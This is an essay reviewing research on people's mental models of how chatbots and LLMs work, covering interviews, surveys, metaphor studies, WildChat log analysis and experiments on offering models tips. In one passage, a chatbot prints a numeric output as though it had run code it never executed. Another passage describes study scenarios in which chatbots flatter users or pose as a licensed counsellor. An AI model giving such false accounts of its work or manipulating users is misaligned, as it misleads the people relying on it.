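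About 80% of the 38 interviewees called AI a machine, software or a tool, though they disagreed about what kind. Many described a language processor that works out what the user wants, passes the request to the right algorithm and turns the result back into ordinary language. Others described a sophisticated search engine, or a blend of search and language processing. Another common answer was a pattern recogniser that automates tasks by applying learned patterns and rules.

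The search engine explanation is the lookup belief. The language processor explanation is wrong for a bare model, which has no separate algorithm to pass the request to, but roughly right for a product that can call a search engine or run code. It also includes some of the program belief, since an algorithm chosen for a job would presumably do it the same way each time. The pattern recogniser explanation is closest to the technical account, although "rules" suggests more exactness than sampling allows.

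The other 20%, or about eight people, used human terms such as colleague, companion or assistant. One said, "I'd want it to be like a colleague, someone who understands my work". The speaker was describing a product they wanted, so we learn little about how they think it works. Less experienced programmers tended to compare AI to a teacher or an expert, while experienced ones often compared it to an intern or junior engineer, which implies that its work needs much more checking.

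Zakharov and colleagues also claim that developers who see AI as a tool hold it to stricter technical standards. These developers want few hallucinations (made-up statements), a consistent code style and up-to-date information, and they are more likely to stop using AI if they don't get them. Developers who see AI as a teammate also have technical standards, but they appreciate the faster work and the relief from tedious tasks, and they forgive its limitations much as they would a colleague's. This is plausible, because most people tolerate mistakes from a new colleague that they wouldn't accept from a calculator.

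The evidence for it is thin, though. Zakharov and colleagues don't report how many people in each group had stopped using AI, and one group had only about eight members. The way the company chose its interviewees also makes the comparison harder. *Bridging Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs* (Sergeyuk, Koshchenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the original interviews and lists 35 participants, not 38. The researchers recruited among JetBrains users and picked 15 who used AI in their editor, 12 who had tried it and given up, and 8 who had never used it. So about a third of the sample had already abandoned AI when the interviewers asked them to define it. A developer who has dropped an assistant after bad suggestions may call it a mere tool because it disappointed her.

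Developers also have reasons to avoid AI that are unrelated to what they think it is. Some interviewees worked under company or national restrictions, and one said that regulations kept his firm from using AI that sends data to the cloud. Such a rule restricts developers whether they see AI as a teammate or a tool. The evidence for a contrast between novices and veterans is also weak, because 28 of the 35 interviewees were senior staff and only two were juniors.

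### Counting roles

In January 2025 the JetBrains researchers followed up with an online survey, which 102 people completed. Respondents chose the roles they gave to AI from a list of 13, including tool, reference guide, reviewer and junior colleague, and could add their own. They also answered 12 standard questions about technology acceptance, six on how useful they found AI development tools and six on how easy they found them to use.

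Of the 102 respondents, 70 ticked "assistant" and 69 ticked "tool", so at least 37 must have ticked both. This overlap fits poorly with the division into tool and teammate, because Zakharov and colleagues had treated "assistant" as a human term when they analysed the interviews.

They then ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying factor. They named the two resulting factors expert roles ("reviewer", "advisor" and "problem solver") and support roles ("assistant", "reference guide" and "tool"). This split separates judging from helping, which differs from the division in the interviews, because a person can think of either as a job for software or for a colleague. A separate analysis did place "mentor", "teacher" and "colleague" in a cluster away from "assistant" and "tool", so respondents may distinguish the more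 human roles from tool-like ones, with "assistant" on the tool side.

The main result is a set of correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| | Perceived usefulness | Perceived ease of use | Number of AI tools tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of roles ticked | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Expert roles | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Support roles | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Years of coding experience | −0.05 | −0.11 | 0.18 |

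People who gave AI more roles found it more useful and easier to use. A correlation of 0.59 means that about 35% of the variation in one quantity goes with the other (0.59 squared), which is a lot for a survey of attitudes. Zakharov and colleagues conclude that "Mental Models of AI directly influence technology adoption decisions".

The survey can't support that conclusion. A developer who finds an assistant useful will probably use it for more kinds of work, such as looking things up, writing code and reviewing it, and so select more roles for it. Someone who tends to agree with survey items would also score high on both usefulness and number of roles.

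The number of roles developers ticked also doesn't show how they think the model works. A developer who thinks it retrieves stored code and one who thinks it predicts tokens could both tick "assistant", "tool" and "reference guide", so the survey hardly measured mental models.

The two acceptance scales correlate with each other at 0.94. Respondents who rated AI useful nearly always rated it easy to use as well, so both scales may mostly reflect how much a person likes these tools. If so, the correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 are close to being a single finding. Neither scale measures adoption. The number of AI tools a person has tried is a closer measure, and its correlation with roles is lower, at 0.28, or about 8% of the variation. Even that number is ambiguous, since a person may try several tools because the first ones were bad.

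The survey also didn't test the claim about who forgives AI and who gives up on it, since it didn't ask whether people had stopped using AI. It offers slight support for the contrast between novices and veterans. More experienced coders were somewhat less likely to give AI expert roles, but the correlation (−0.20) wasn't statistically significant.

Zakharov and colleagues suggest that toolmakers should take care over how they introduce an assistant, because users may supervise it appropriately if it is presented as a junior developer but rely on it too much if it is presented as an expert. This hypothesis is sensible, and researchers could test it by giving two groups of developers the same assistant with different descriptions.

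### Search as the usual explanation

Some of the JetBrains developers described the system as a search engine, and so do people in nearly every other interview study. Michelle Brachman and colleagues studied 24 people at a large international technology company who used an agentic chatbot, one that can take some steps on its own, to look for information. According to a summary of the study in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 talked about search and only 9 mentioned language models or similar concepts. The task may partly explain this, since people who have just spent a session looking for information are likely to talk about search. They were also partly right, because the chatbot did consult sources.

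Participants who knew that the system searched still judged its answers poorly. Many judged a response by simple signs such as its length and paid less attention to whether its sources were credible, and they were highly confident in wrong answers. A search engine traditionally lists pages and lets the reader choose among them, so someone who thinks of a chatbot the same way may overlook that the model has chosen and reworded the material.

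Programming students gave a cruder version of the same explanation. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 120 students at three US institutions who had completed one programming course. Each student wrote prompts to get a model to produce eight short functions of the kind the course had covered. The researchers showed students examples of inputs and correct outputs for each problem, because students might have copied a written description into the prompt. Software then tested the generated code. Students struggled both to write prompts and to repair the ones that failed.

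Afterwards Nguyen and colleagues asked the students how they thought the model worked. Most of those who gave an example described it as matching keywords or looking words up in a dictionary, which combines the lookup belief with the program belief. The researchers found the students' mental models very different from how LLMs work. A dictionary returns the same entry every time, so this theory can't explain why the same prompt may produce working code on one attempt and faulty code on the next. A student who holds it has reason to hunt for the right keyword when a prompt fails, rather than run the same prompt again.

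Some people who don't write code also hold this belief. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, found that participants often assumed the system rephrased online sources or searched databases.

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they built their theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using the chatbots, and comparing them to familiar objects. These comparisons may explain why people think of chatbots as search engines, since a search engine is about the most familiar object that takes typed questions, and a chatbot's text box looks much like a search box. The terms people pick up can also mislead them, since "machine learning" could easily suggest a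 system that learns from each conversation.

Participants spent much of these focus groups discussing where chatbots get their knowledge, what chatbots are like, and what people expect of them. Li and colleagues conclude that these folk theories shape people's strategies for using chatbots. Their evidence is what people said in group discussion, where others can quickly adopt one person's analogy. Focus groups are therefore a good way to observe how a folk theory spreads, but they don't reliably show what each participant believed beforehand.

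### What technical training changes

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study about what people are willing to disclose to chatbots, describes three ways its participants thought ChatGPT produces a reply. Some thought of it as magic, where a message goes in, something happens and an answer comes out. Others thought of it as a "super searcher", with separate parts for understanding the question, gathering information and writing the reply. A third group, all of whom had technical backgrounds, thought of it as a stochastic parrot and understood that a single trained model generates the response.

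A technical background seems to help people reach the single-model picture, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The JetBrains interviews were with professional developers, most of them senior, and many of them described an LLM as a system that parses a request, routes it to an algorithm and translates the result. This is the "super searcher" with an algorithm in place of the search. Their training may even encourage this view, because software engineers build systems out of parts with defined jobs and so have good reason to expect such parts in other people's systems.

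More specific training does change what people say. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text, both before and after training models themselves. Across 162 pairs of answers, mentions of misconceptions, such as that the model searches the web or mistranslates from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Afterwards, the students often blamed too little training data or too short a training run. The researchers judged that the exercise did not give students complete or expert mental models, and the new answers may show one gap. Too little data is a good explanation for the failures of a small classroom model, but it explains much less about why a commercial model trained on a large part of the internet still invents references.

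Technical people may also react differently when a system goes wrong. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people responded to nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science or a lot of experience with LLMs treated a strange answer as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as something the model had done of its own accord, found it uncanny and came away with a general fear of AI.

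The experts' calmer reaction is probably better for getting work done, but the word "error" can mislead too. To a programmer, an error usually means a fault that someone can find and fix. But when a model gives the wrong line of Python because the software sampled a token with a probability of 0.20, every component has worked as designed. The first group included heavy users as well as computer scientists, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from education and how much from having seen many strange answers before.

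### One person, several explanations

In the studies so far, each person seems to have one explanation, largely because the researchers sorted people into groups. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found less orderly explanations in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, for which they interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about manipulation. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two possible chatbot replies, one of them manipulative. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are on a spiritual path. One reply praises their courage, and the other acknowledges their feelings and urges them to speak to a healthcare provider.

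Some participants in Shi and colleagues' study explained flattering or authoritative replies as attempts by the system to persuade them. Others insisted it was merely predicting text. A third group said the model had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues don't say how many people gave each explanation.

People in the third group hold the autocomplete belief but talk as if they held the reasoner belief. This can be consistent. As Shevlin argued, treating a chatbot as an assistant with aims is a good way to predict what it will say, and a person can do that while denying that it has any. People sometimes also talk this way because they lack other words. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews with chatbot users in the United States and India, reports that they had no clear vocabulary for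 how chatbots process information and so used words for human activities, such as "thinking". So the developer who wanted a colleague may not have believed he had one, and an interviewer can't safely infer a reasoner belief when someone says that a model "thinks".

Explanations also vary with the example. When the chatbot in a scenario posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company and 8 blamed the model. When it produced a list of academic references that looked invented, 11 blamed the company and 13 blamed the model. So at least 11 people who blamed the company in the counsellor scenario didn't blame it in the references scenario. People who blame the model aren't necessarily explaining how it works, but they are treating it as the source of its own behaviour, and many of them seem to do so only in some cases.

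Shi and colleagues suggest that these explanations affect how easily a chatbot can manipulate someone. People who see an intention to persuade may lower their guard, as they might with a friendly person, while those who see only text prediction may resist influence but miss subtle cues. The first claim is doubtful, because someone who suspects a motive has a reason to be on guard. Several participants who spotted the manipulation described it in terms of motives, including one who said that the chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". The study didn't compare how well the three groups recognised manipulation, so its results don't show whether the suggestion is right.

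The paper compared recognition with how well people thought they understood LLMs, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found no clear relationship. Eight of the 34 participants gave computer science as their field, so the sample had a fair amount of technical knowledge. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small, people rated their own understanding, and the recognition figures conflict. The paper reports 310 recognised cases out of 374, but also an average of roughly 7.5 out of 11 per person, which would make a total of about 255.

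### From what people say to what they do

None of these studies can show how common a belief is. Brachman's 24 participants all worked for one company and had just used a chatbot to find information. In the JetBrains interviews, 80% of participants called AI a tool, but the researchers had deliberately balanced the sample between users, former users and people who had never tried it. The figure might have been quite different if they had interviewed only enthusiasts.

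The questions also differed, and "What is AI?", "How does this chatbot produce its answers?" and "Who is responsible for this reply?" invite different kinds of answer from the same person. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, points out that the methods vary even more. Some researchers hold interviews, while others have people think aloud as they work, make drawings, sort cards or predict what a system will do. Each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

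Hardly anyone in these interviews states the program belief, that a model carries out instructions exactly and repeatably, although the students' dictionaries and the developers' algorithms both imply something like it. The belief may be rare, or it may be so natural to people who work with software that they never think to mention it, like the woman in Kempton's study who kept turning up the heat and didn't know she had a theory of the thermostat. An interviewer could find out by asking a developer whether the same prompt will produce the same code tomorrow.

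Interviews are even weaker evidence about behaviour, because people are describing their own. In Brachman's study, 16 of the 24 participants wanted more detail about the system's logic and reasoning, but only 11 of those 16 opened the details the chatbot provided. The students who trained their own models gave better explanations afterwards, but their written answers can't show whether they later checked a chatbot's output more carefully. To show that a belief changes behaviour, researchers would have to change the belief, keep the system the same and record what people then do.

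Sanchez and colleagues give an example of a belief that could do real damage, which is that a coding agent can't read the files listed in a project's `.gitignore`. This list tells version-control software which files to leave out of the project's shared record, often because they contain passwords or keys. A developer who holds this belief may end up sending those secrets to the company that runs the model. She might still explain tokens, training and sampling very well in an interview, and the mistake would come to light only if someone asked her which files the agent can open.

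## Surveys: how common each belief is

A few pollsters have tried to measure how common these beliefs are. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. They weighted the sample to represent the adult population and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points. The institute's analysis mostly covered attitudes to AI, but it released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used that dataset to calculate the results on how people think AI works.

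| Answer offered | Share choosing it | Nearest common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Lookup |
| Guessing what words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% | Autocomplete |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Program |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | None |

Regular users did no better: 44% chose the database answer and 27% chose prediction. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes. If those are the regular users, there were roughly 690 of them and their margin of error is closer to 6 points, so the one-point differences are well within it.

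People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write. The correct answer, that it "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles", was chosen by 39%. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users did better than others on this question. At least 11% of the sample (39 minus 28) must have known that AI learns from text but not chosen prediction as the way it answers. This may be because a person who hears that a model has read a vast number of books pictures a machine that keeps the books and consults them.

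### Problems with the question

The database answer is wrong about a language model on its own, but the respondents were presumably thinking of products. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should I Trust This?* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now commonly show sources or links with their answers. Someone who has watched a chatbot search the web and list the pages it found may choose "looking up the exact answer in a database" because it is the closest option. That option is still inaccurate, since the model writes the reply, but the prediction option leaves out the search. O'Brien and colleagues class belief in database lookup as a misconception about a particular tool, so whether a respondent is wrong, and how badly, depends on which tool she had in mind.

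An engineer who could explain sampling would choose the prediction option, and so would someone who thinks AI is "just autocomplete" and can't do arithmetic. The word "guessing" may also attract people who have a low opinion of AI and put off people who know how it works but find the word unfair. The question has no option for people who believe that a model thinks a problem through.

Other researchers have worded the question differently. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) is an experiment in which some participants watched a short video that presented LLMs as machines and then took a quiz on how they work. One question offered four accounts of how LLMs generate text: predicting the next most likely word, copying text they have seen, using search engines, and following strict rules. These options usefully separate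 copying from searching, though a user of a chatbot with web search could still defend both the prediction and search answers. The intended answer, prediction, is also slightly inaccurate because a model doesn't always produce the most likely word, as another question in the quiz reflects.

Searchlight's four shares add up to 100%, so none is left for people who didn't know, and there are probably many of them. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked 63 students an open question about why AI makes things up. Of these, 11 gave no answer and 9 answered but said they were unsure. One student wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned". The paper counted this as a belief in an internal database, but the word "learned" means it could also be a rough attempt to describe learned patterns.

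Some of Searchlight's respondents may not have tried to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes survey-takers who do this, hurrying through to collect a reward. If some respondents ticked one of the four answers at random, they made up at most about 24% of the sample, since only 6% chose the hidden human writer. Removing that 24% would leave the database with 51% of the remaining answers and prediction with 29%, so the ranking would not change.

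Guessing could distort the results more if people guessed sensibly. A person with no idea would probably rule out the hidden writer and pick at random from the other three answers. If everyone who chose the script was guessing this way, then 63% of the sample was guessing, and only 24% really believed in the database and 7% in prediction. The truth is unlikely to be that extreme, but the 45% who chose the database surely include people who had no opinion until a pollster asked for one.

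People may also have more than one opinion, and a survey question that allows only one answer records whichever came to mind first. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about what a chatbot's stated confidence means. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. Several switched between these interpretations during the interview.

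### Does the lookup belief make people trust AI too much?

Mishra worries that people who think AI looks up verified facts will trust it too much, and suggests that this may cause many problems with AI misinformation. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the percentages can't confirm it because they don't show whether respondents who chose the database answer trusted AI more than the others did.

Some evidence counts against a simple link. In the same poll, 51% correctly explained what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", so at least 23% of the sample knew this and still didn't choose prediction. That question tested a piece of jargon. 21% thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, could identify "LLM". A person can easily know that a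 chatbot gets things wrong without knowing either term, so the poll is weak evidence for Mishra's conclusion that the other half of the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said that it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. Respondents first saw a definition of generative AI as something that creates new content from learned patterns, which may have influenced some answers. If both this 70% and Searchlight's 45% are about right, at least 15% of adults hold the database belief and also expect mistakes, which is consistent because databases can contain errors.

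Many people also say they check AI output. About three quarters of respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they do so at least some of the time. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most also said they check sometimes, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. Neither survey shows whether people who believe that models look up their answers check less than others do. Finding out would require asking the same respondents about both their belief and their checking.

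### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works". They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in 12 of the months from May 2023 to August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and gave a reason. The researchers assured them that accuracy didn't matter. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups with the help of clustering software.

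The most common metaphors for AI were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Another 5% of people compared it to a library or encyclopedia. So about 14% chose a metaphor close to the lookup belief, while 10% chose the brain, which is closest to the reasoner belief. One participant described a computer that predicts the next word and has "no understanding", which is almost exactly the autocomplete belief, but none of the 20 groups of metaphors is about prediction. Few members of the public seem to have thought of this comparison, which technical critics of AI often make.

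The 14% isn't a better estimate than Searchlight's 45%, because a person who compares AI to a genie may also think that it looks things up, and some answers were hardly about mechanism at all ("It grinds my gears"). In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 3% named search engines as the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI. The share of Americans who seem to hold something like the lookup view therefore ranges from almost none to nearly half, depending on the question.

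Cheng and colleagues repeated their question and found that comparisons to computers, search engines and mirrors became less common over time, while comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common. The share of human-like metaphors grew by 34%. But 45% of Searchlight's respondents still chose the database a year after the last of this data, so the shift may not mean that the lookup belief was giving way to the reasoner belief.

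The measure of human-likeness is also a loose guide to what people believe. The researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. But one participant compared AI to a professor because "it always has the answer", a reason that would also fit an encyclopedia. Verasight asked a more direct question in *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*. In September 2025, 37% of 353 American adults said that their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said that it doesn't, and 16% weren't sure, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Believing that an assistant has intentions is related to believing that it reasons like a person, but not quite the same.

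Cheng and colleagues report that metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Their full statistical model explained 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people use AI explained 12% and 10% by themselves. Adding which of the 20 metaphors a person chose raised these figures by only 3 and 2 percentage points, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like the wording was raised them by another 6 and 5.

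Even that extra contribution is hard to interpret. Someone who writes that AI is like a wise old friend with helpful advice has already said that she likes it, so it's unsurprising that she also trusts it. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't show whether metaphors change behaviour or whether using AI changes the metaphors.

### What surveys ask developers

All of these are surveys of the general public. Men and people under 38 were more likely than others to compare AI to a search engine. Many software developers are men under 38, but the finding is very indirect evidence of what developers think.

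No published survey appears to have asked a sizeable group of developers how a model produces its answers, so there is no measure of how common the four beliefs are among engineers. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to the 103 questions in its *Developer Survey 2026*. The AI results in the survey's overview cover use, attitudes, trust and sources. On trust, 14,304 people responded.

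| "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents?" | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase on the previous year's 31%. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) had reported that trust was falling. Most of the jump probably comes from a change in the question. The 2025 result was about trust in the accuracy of AI output, which The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* put at 33%, down from 43% a year earlier. The 87% includes developers who trust AI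 output only when they can easily verify it, and they could consistently have said in 2025 that they didn't trust its accuracy. Without this group, the figure is 39%.

Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

The larger problem is that the answers about trust fit any of the theories, so they don't show which one a developer believes. A developer who thinks a model retrieves stored code may want to verify it because the stored copy could be out of date. Another, who thinks the model produces likely text, may want to verify it because likely code can be wrong. Both would give the same survey answer, though the first might look up the version number and the second might run the tests. Similarly, of the 93% who told Stack Overflow that it is at least somewhat important for AI answers to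 cite their sources, some may want to see the record the answer came from, and others may want an independent source to check it against.

Smaller surveys have the same gap. Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, print the questionnaire they gave to 131 software professionals, which covers tasks, benefits, limitations and whether people would use generated code in production without human validation. They screened participants for basic programming knowledge, such as recognising common data structures, but not for knowledge of LLMs. They also asked whether participants had formal training in AI or LLMs before using them for coding, and 47% had some. de Brito (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, asked 46 professionals about benefits and risks. The JetBrains survey counted the roles that developers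 give to AI.

Asking developers to rate their own understanding wouldn't show how common each belief is, because self-ratings measure confidence. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) asked 330 members of the public to rate their technical understanding, and the average was 2.82 out of 5. People who rate themselves low may still have detailed beliefs. Bill, in Kempton's study, called himself ignorant about thermostats but had a complete theory of how they work.

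A better survey would ask about the model and the product separately, allow multiple answers and "don't know", and ask what people check. A good hypothesis to test, suggested by *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), is that misunderstanding how ChatGPT works affects how carefully people verify code. Several scientists in that study described ChatGPT as a search engine, and some used it as a calculator or said it could compute like one. The researchers reasoned that a person who thinks ChatGPT consults a software library's documentation, as a Google search would, might see no need to read the documentation herself. They called for research on whether such misunderstandings affect verification.

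## What prompts and instruction files reveal

A chat log records what people typed while trying to get something done, without a pollster asking their opinion, but a researcher has to infer their beliefs from their requests. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with programmers, and their results show how much can be inferred this way.

### From a workshop to 500 conversations

The project began in November 2024 at a symposium in Copenhagen, where about 45 software engineering researchers shared stories of confused programmers they had taught or studied. O'Brien and five co-authors then sorted the stories and added findings from published work. One author had a colleague who thought that uploading a data file to a university's chatbot would stop it from making things up about that data. Another had a colleague who assumed that an employer's tool could see all the organisation's data. In an earlier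 study, a participant believed that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot ignored comments in code, and so thought comments could be used to hide information from it.

These stories show which mistakes experts have noticed, but not whether those mistakes turn up in ordinary use. To find out, the team used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered it by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their transcripts. The users were anonymous, but the chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Zhao and colleagues thought most users probably had some connection to IT.

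WildChat suits this purpose because researchers know what the chatbot could do, so they can identify requests for things it couldn't. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it couldn't search the web, open files, run code, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

The team found 11,418 English-language conversations containing Python code and drew 500 at random. Two authors read 250 each and labelled any prompt that suggested a misconception. They set aside 85 conversations that turned out not to be in English and 7 that weren't about Python. They then reviewed each other's 78 flagged cases, merged overlapping labels, and had a third author settle the remaining disputes. In 50 conversations, about 12% of the remaining 408, at least two people saw a likely misconception.

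| What the prompt seemed to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can open a web page or knows its contents | 20 |
| It can make checks that require running the code | 14 |
| It can evaluate algebra | 7 |
| It can run a program | 4 |
| It remembers earlier sessions | 4 |
| It can produce images or other non-text output | 3 |
| It can use software on the user's machine | 3 |
| It can restrict itself to certain sources | 2 |
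| It has up-to-date information | 1 |
| It can clear the chat on command | 1 |
| It can take some other action, such as a screenshot | 1 |

The counts add up to 60 because some conversations had more than one label. One user gave the chatbot a link to a GitHub repository and the name of a data file in it, and asked for a line plot, which required both accessing the web and producing an image. Another user received a program and then told the chatbot to "make the code run and check for input 5".

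### How far the readers agreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 to 0.8 as moderate. The two main readers scored 0.539 after working separately and 0.801 on the final 50, after discussing the cases and revising the labels together.

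Three co-authors who had not helped build the set then labelled 29 of the 50 conversations. Their agreement with the existing labels ranged from 0.433 to 0.504, so roughly half of the disagreement expected by chance remained. The setup made agreement easier, because the three knew that colleagues had already flagged every conversation, and two readers counted as agreeing if they shared even one label.

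The 0.801 agreement mostly shows that people can reach a common reading by discussing the prompts. Someone new to the prompts often reads them differently. Much of the disagreement was about how sure to be before applying the label, since the people who built the set had flagged anything plausible and the newcomers flagged only clear cases. Homework instructions pasted into the chat were also hard to label, because a teacher had written them, not the user. The 50 conversations are best treated as possible cases, and the 12% as a rough estimate of the share of prompts that look suspicious, not the share of programmers who are mistaken.

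### Which beliefs leave a trace

Nearly all the misconceptions in the table are about the product. O'Brien and colleagues found no strong evidence in the logs of misconceptions about the underlying model, although their catalogue includes many of them.

People who believe a chatbot has a feature tend to ask for it. A person who pastes a link and writes "from the data provided here" probably expects the chatbot to open the link, and a researcher can check whether it could. But a person who thinks a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt will usually type the same words as a person who knows about sampling. One WildChat user pasted in 6,021 words of code and old conversation, or about 8,000 tokens, which would fit easily in the 128,000-token window of one of the GPT-4 models. The prompt would look the same whether the user thought that more text is always better or chose the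 material with care.

Requests to remove every error are ambiguous in another way. One user wrote, "Just make sure the function is error proof". Nobody can literally guarantee this by reading the code, because a program may fail only when it runs, for example when the user's computer lacks a library it needs. The user may have thought the chatbot was testing the program, or may have found that demanding wording gets a more thorough answer. Such a demand takes only a few extra words and does no obvious harm, like the extra presses of the CLEAR key that Norman saw calculator users make. Many users who wanted help with a bug pasted in the error message from their own computer, which suggests they knew the chatbot couldn't produce it.

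The logs also show how a chatbot could reinforce a wrong belief. When a user asked what "75% expentional" equates to, the chatbot wrote a short Python program followed by a line of output beginning 2.117. It hadn't run any code, but *e* raised to the power 0.75 is about 2.117, so a user who checked the figure would have had more reason to think that the program had run. O'Brien and colleagues have not yet counted how often the chatbot corrected users' wrong beliefs and how often it responded as if those beliefs were true.

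Many of these requests would be reasonable today. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents can now search the web and run commands. Such an agent could attempt the requests about web pages, running code, checks that need running code, algebra and the user's own machine, which account for 48 of the 60 labels. It still couldn't promise a program with no errors, since a test run reveals only the errors that occur in it. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't open links might now make the opposite mistake and never try giving an agent a link.

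Repeating the study on newer conversations would be useful, but the newer public data are worse. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, found huge unexplained spikes in the release's daily traffic, so it used only the conversations from before September 2024.

In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) instead studied conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share by public link. They compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests that named the action the user wanted ("translate this") fell by 14.9 percentage points, as more prompts left it implied ("here's the song"). Politeness also declined. Šekrst and Karlić infer that users have changed their view of the system and now expect it to work out what they mean.

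This is plausible, but the two samples differ in other ways. Users can leave more unsaid in follow-up prompts, which made up 53.8% of the 2023 prompts and 58.3% of the 2025 ones. That difference could explain at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points. The people who shared conversations in 2025 may also have differed from those who did in 2023. The study set out to describe the general public, and Šekrst and Karlić expected technical users to move the other way, towards longer and more detailed prompts.

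### Tips, threats and good manners

Technical users have also traded advice on wording prompts, some of which treats the model as if it had something to gain or lose. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took the idea of tipping from a social media post proposing that a model gives better responses when offered money. The study's wordings ranged from a refusal to tip to an offer of $1,000.

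Offering a model a tip doesn't show whether a person holds the reasoner belief or the autocomplete belief, because both predict that it should work. Someone who holds the reasoner belief could expect a tip to help because people work harder for money. Someone who holds the autocomplete belief could argue that in human writing, better work may tend to follow the promise of a reward, so a model trained on that writing might continue in the same way.

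*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising a bonus makes models more accurate, using 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model made 20 attempts at each of eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and copying out distorted text. One version of the prompt said that there was no payment, and another promised "a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer". Accuracy was 68.1% with the no-payment prompt and 68.6% with the bonus. Each figure is based on 3,680 answers, so the gap is about 18 answers, well within chance. Accuracy was 68.5% with a prompt that didn't mention money.

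The models solved only a quarter of the sudokus, so they had room to improve. But the experiment capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning text, and counted anything longer as wrong. If a bonus works by making a model write out more steps, this cap could have hidden some of the effect.

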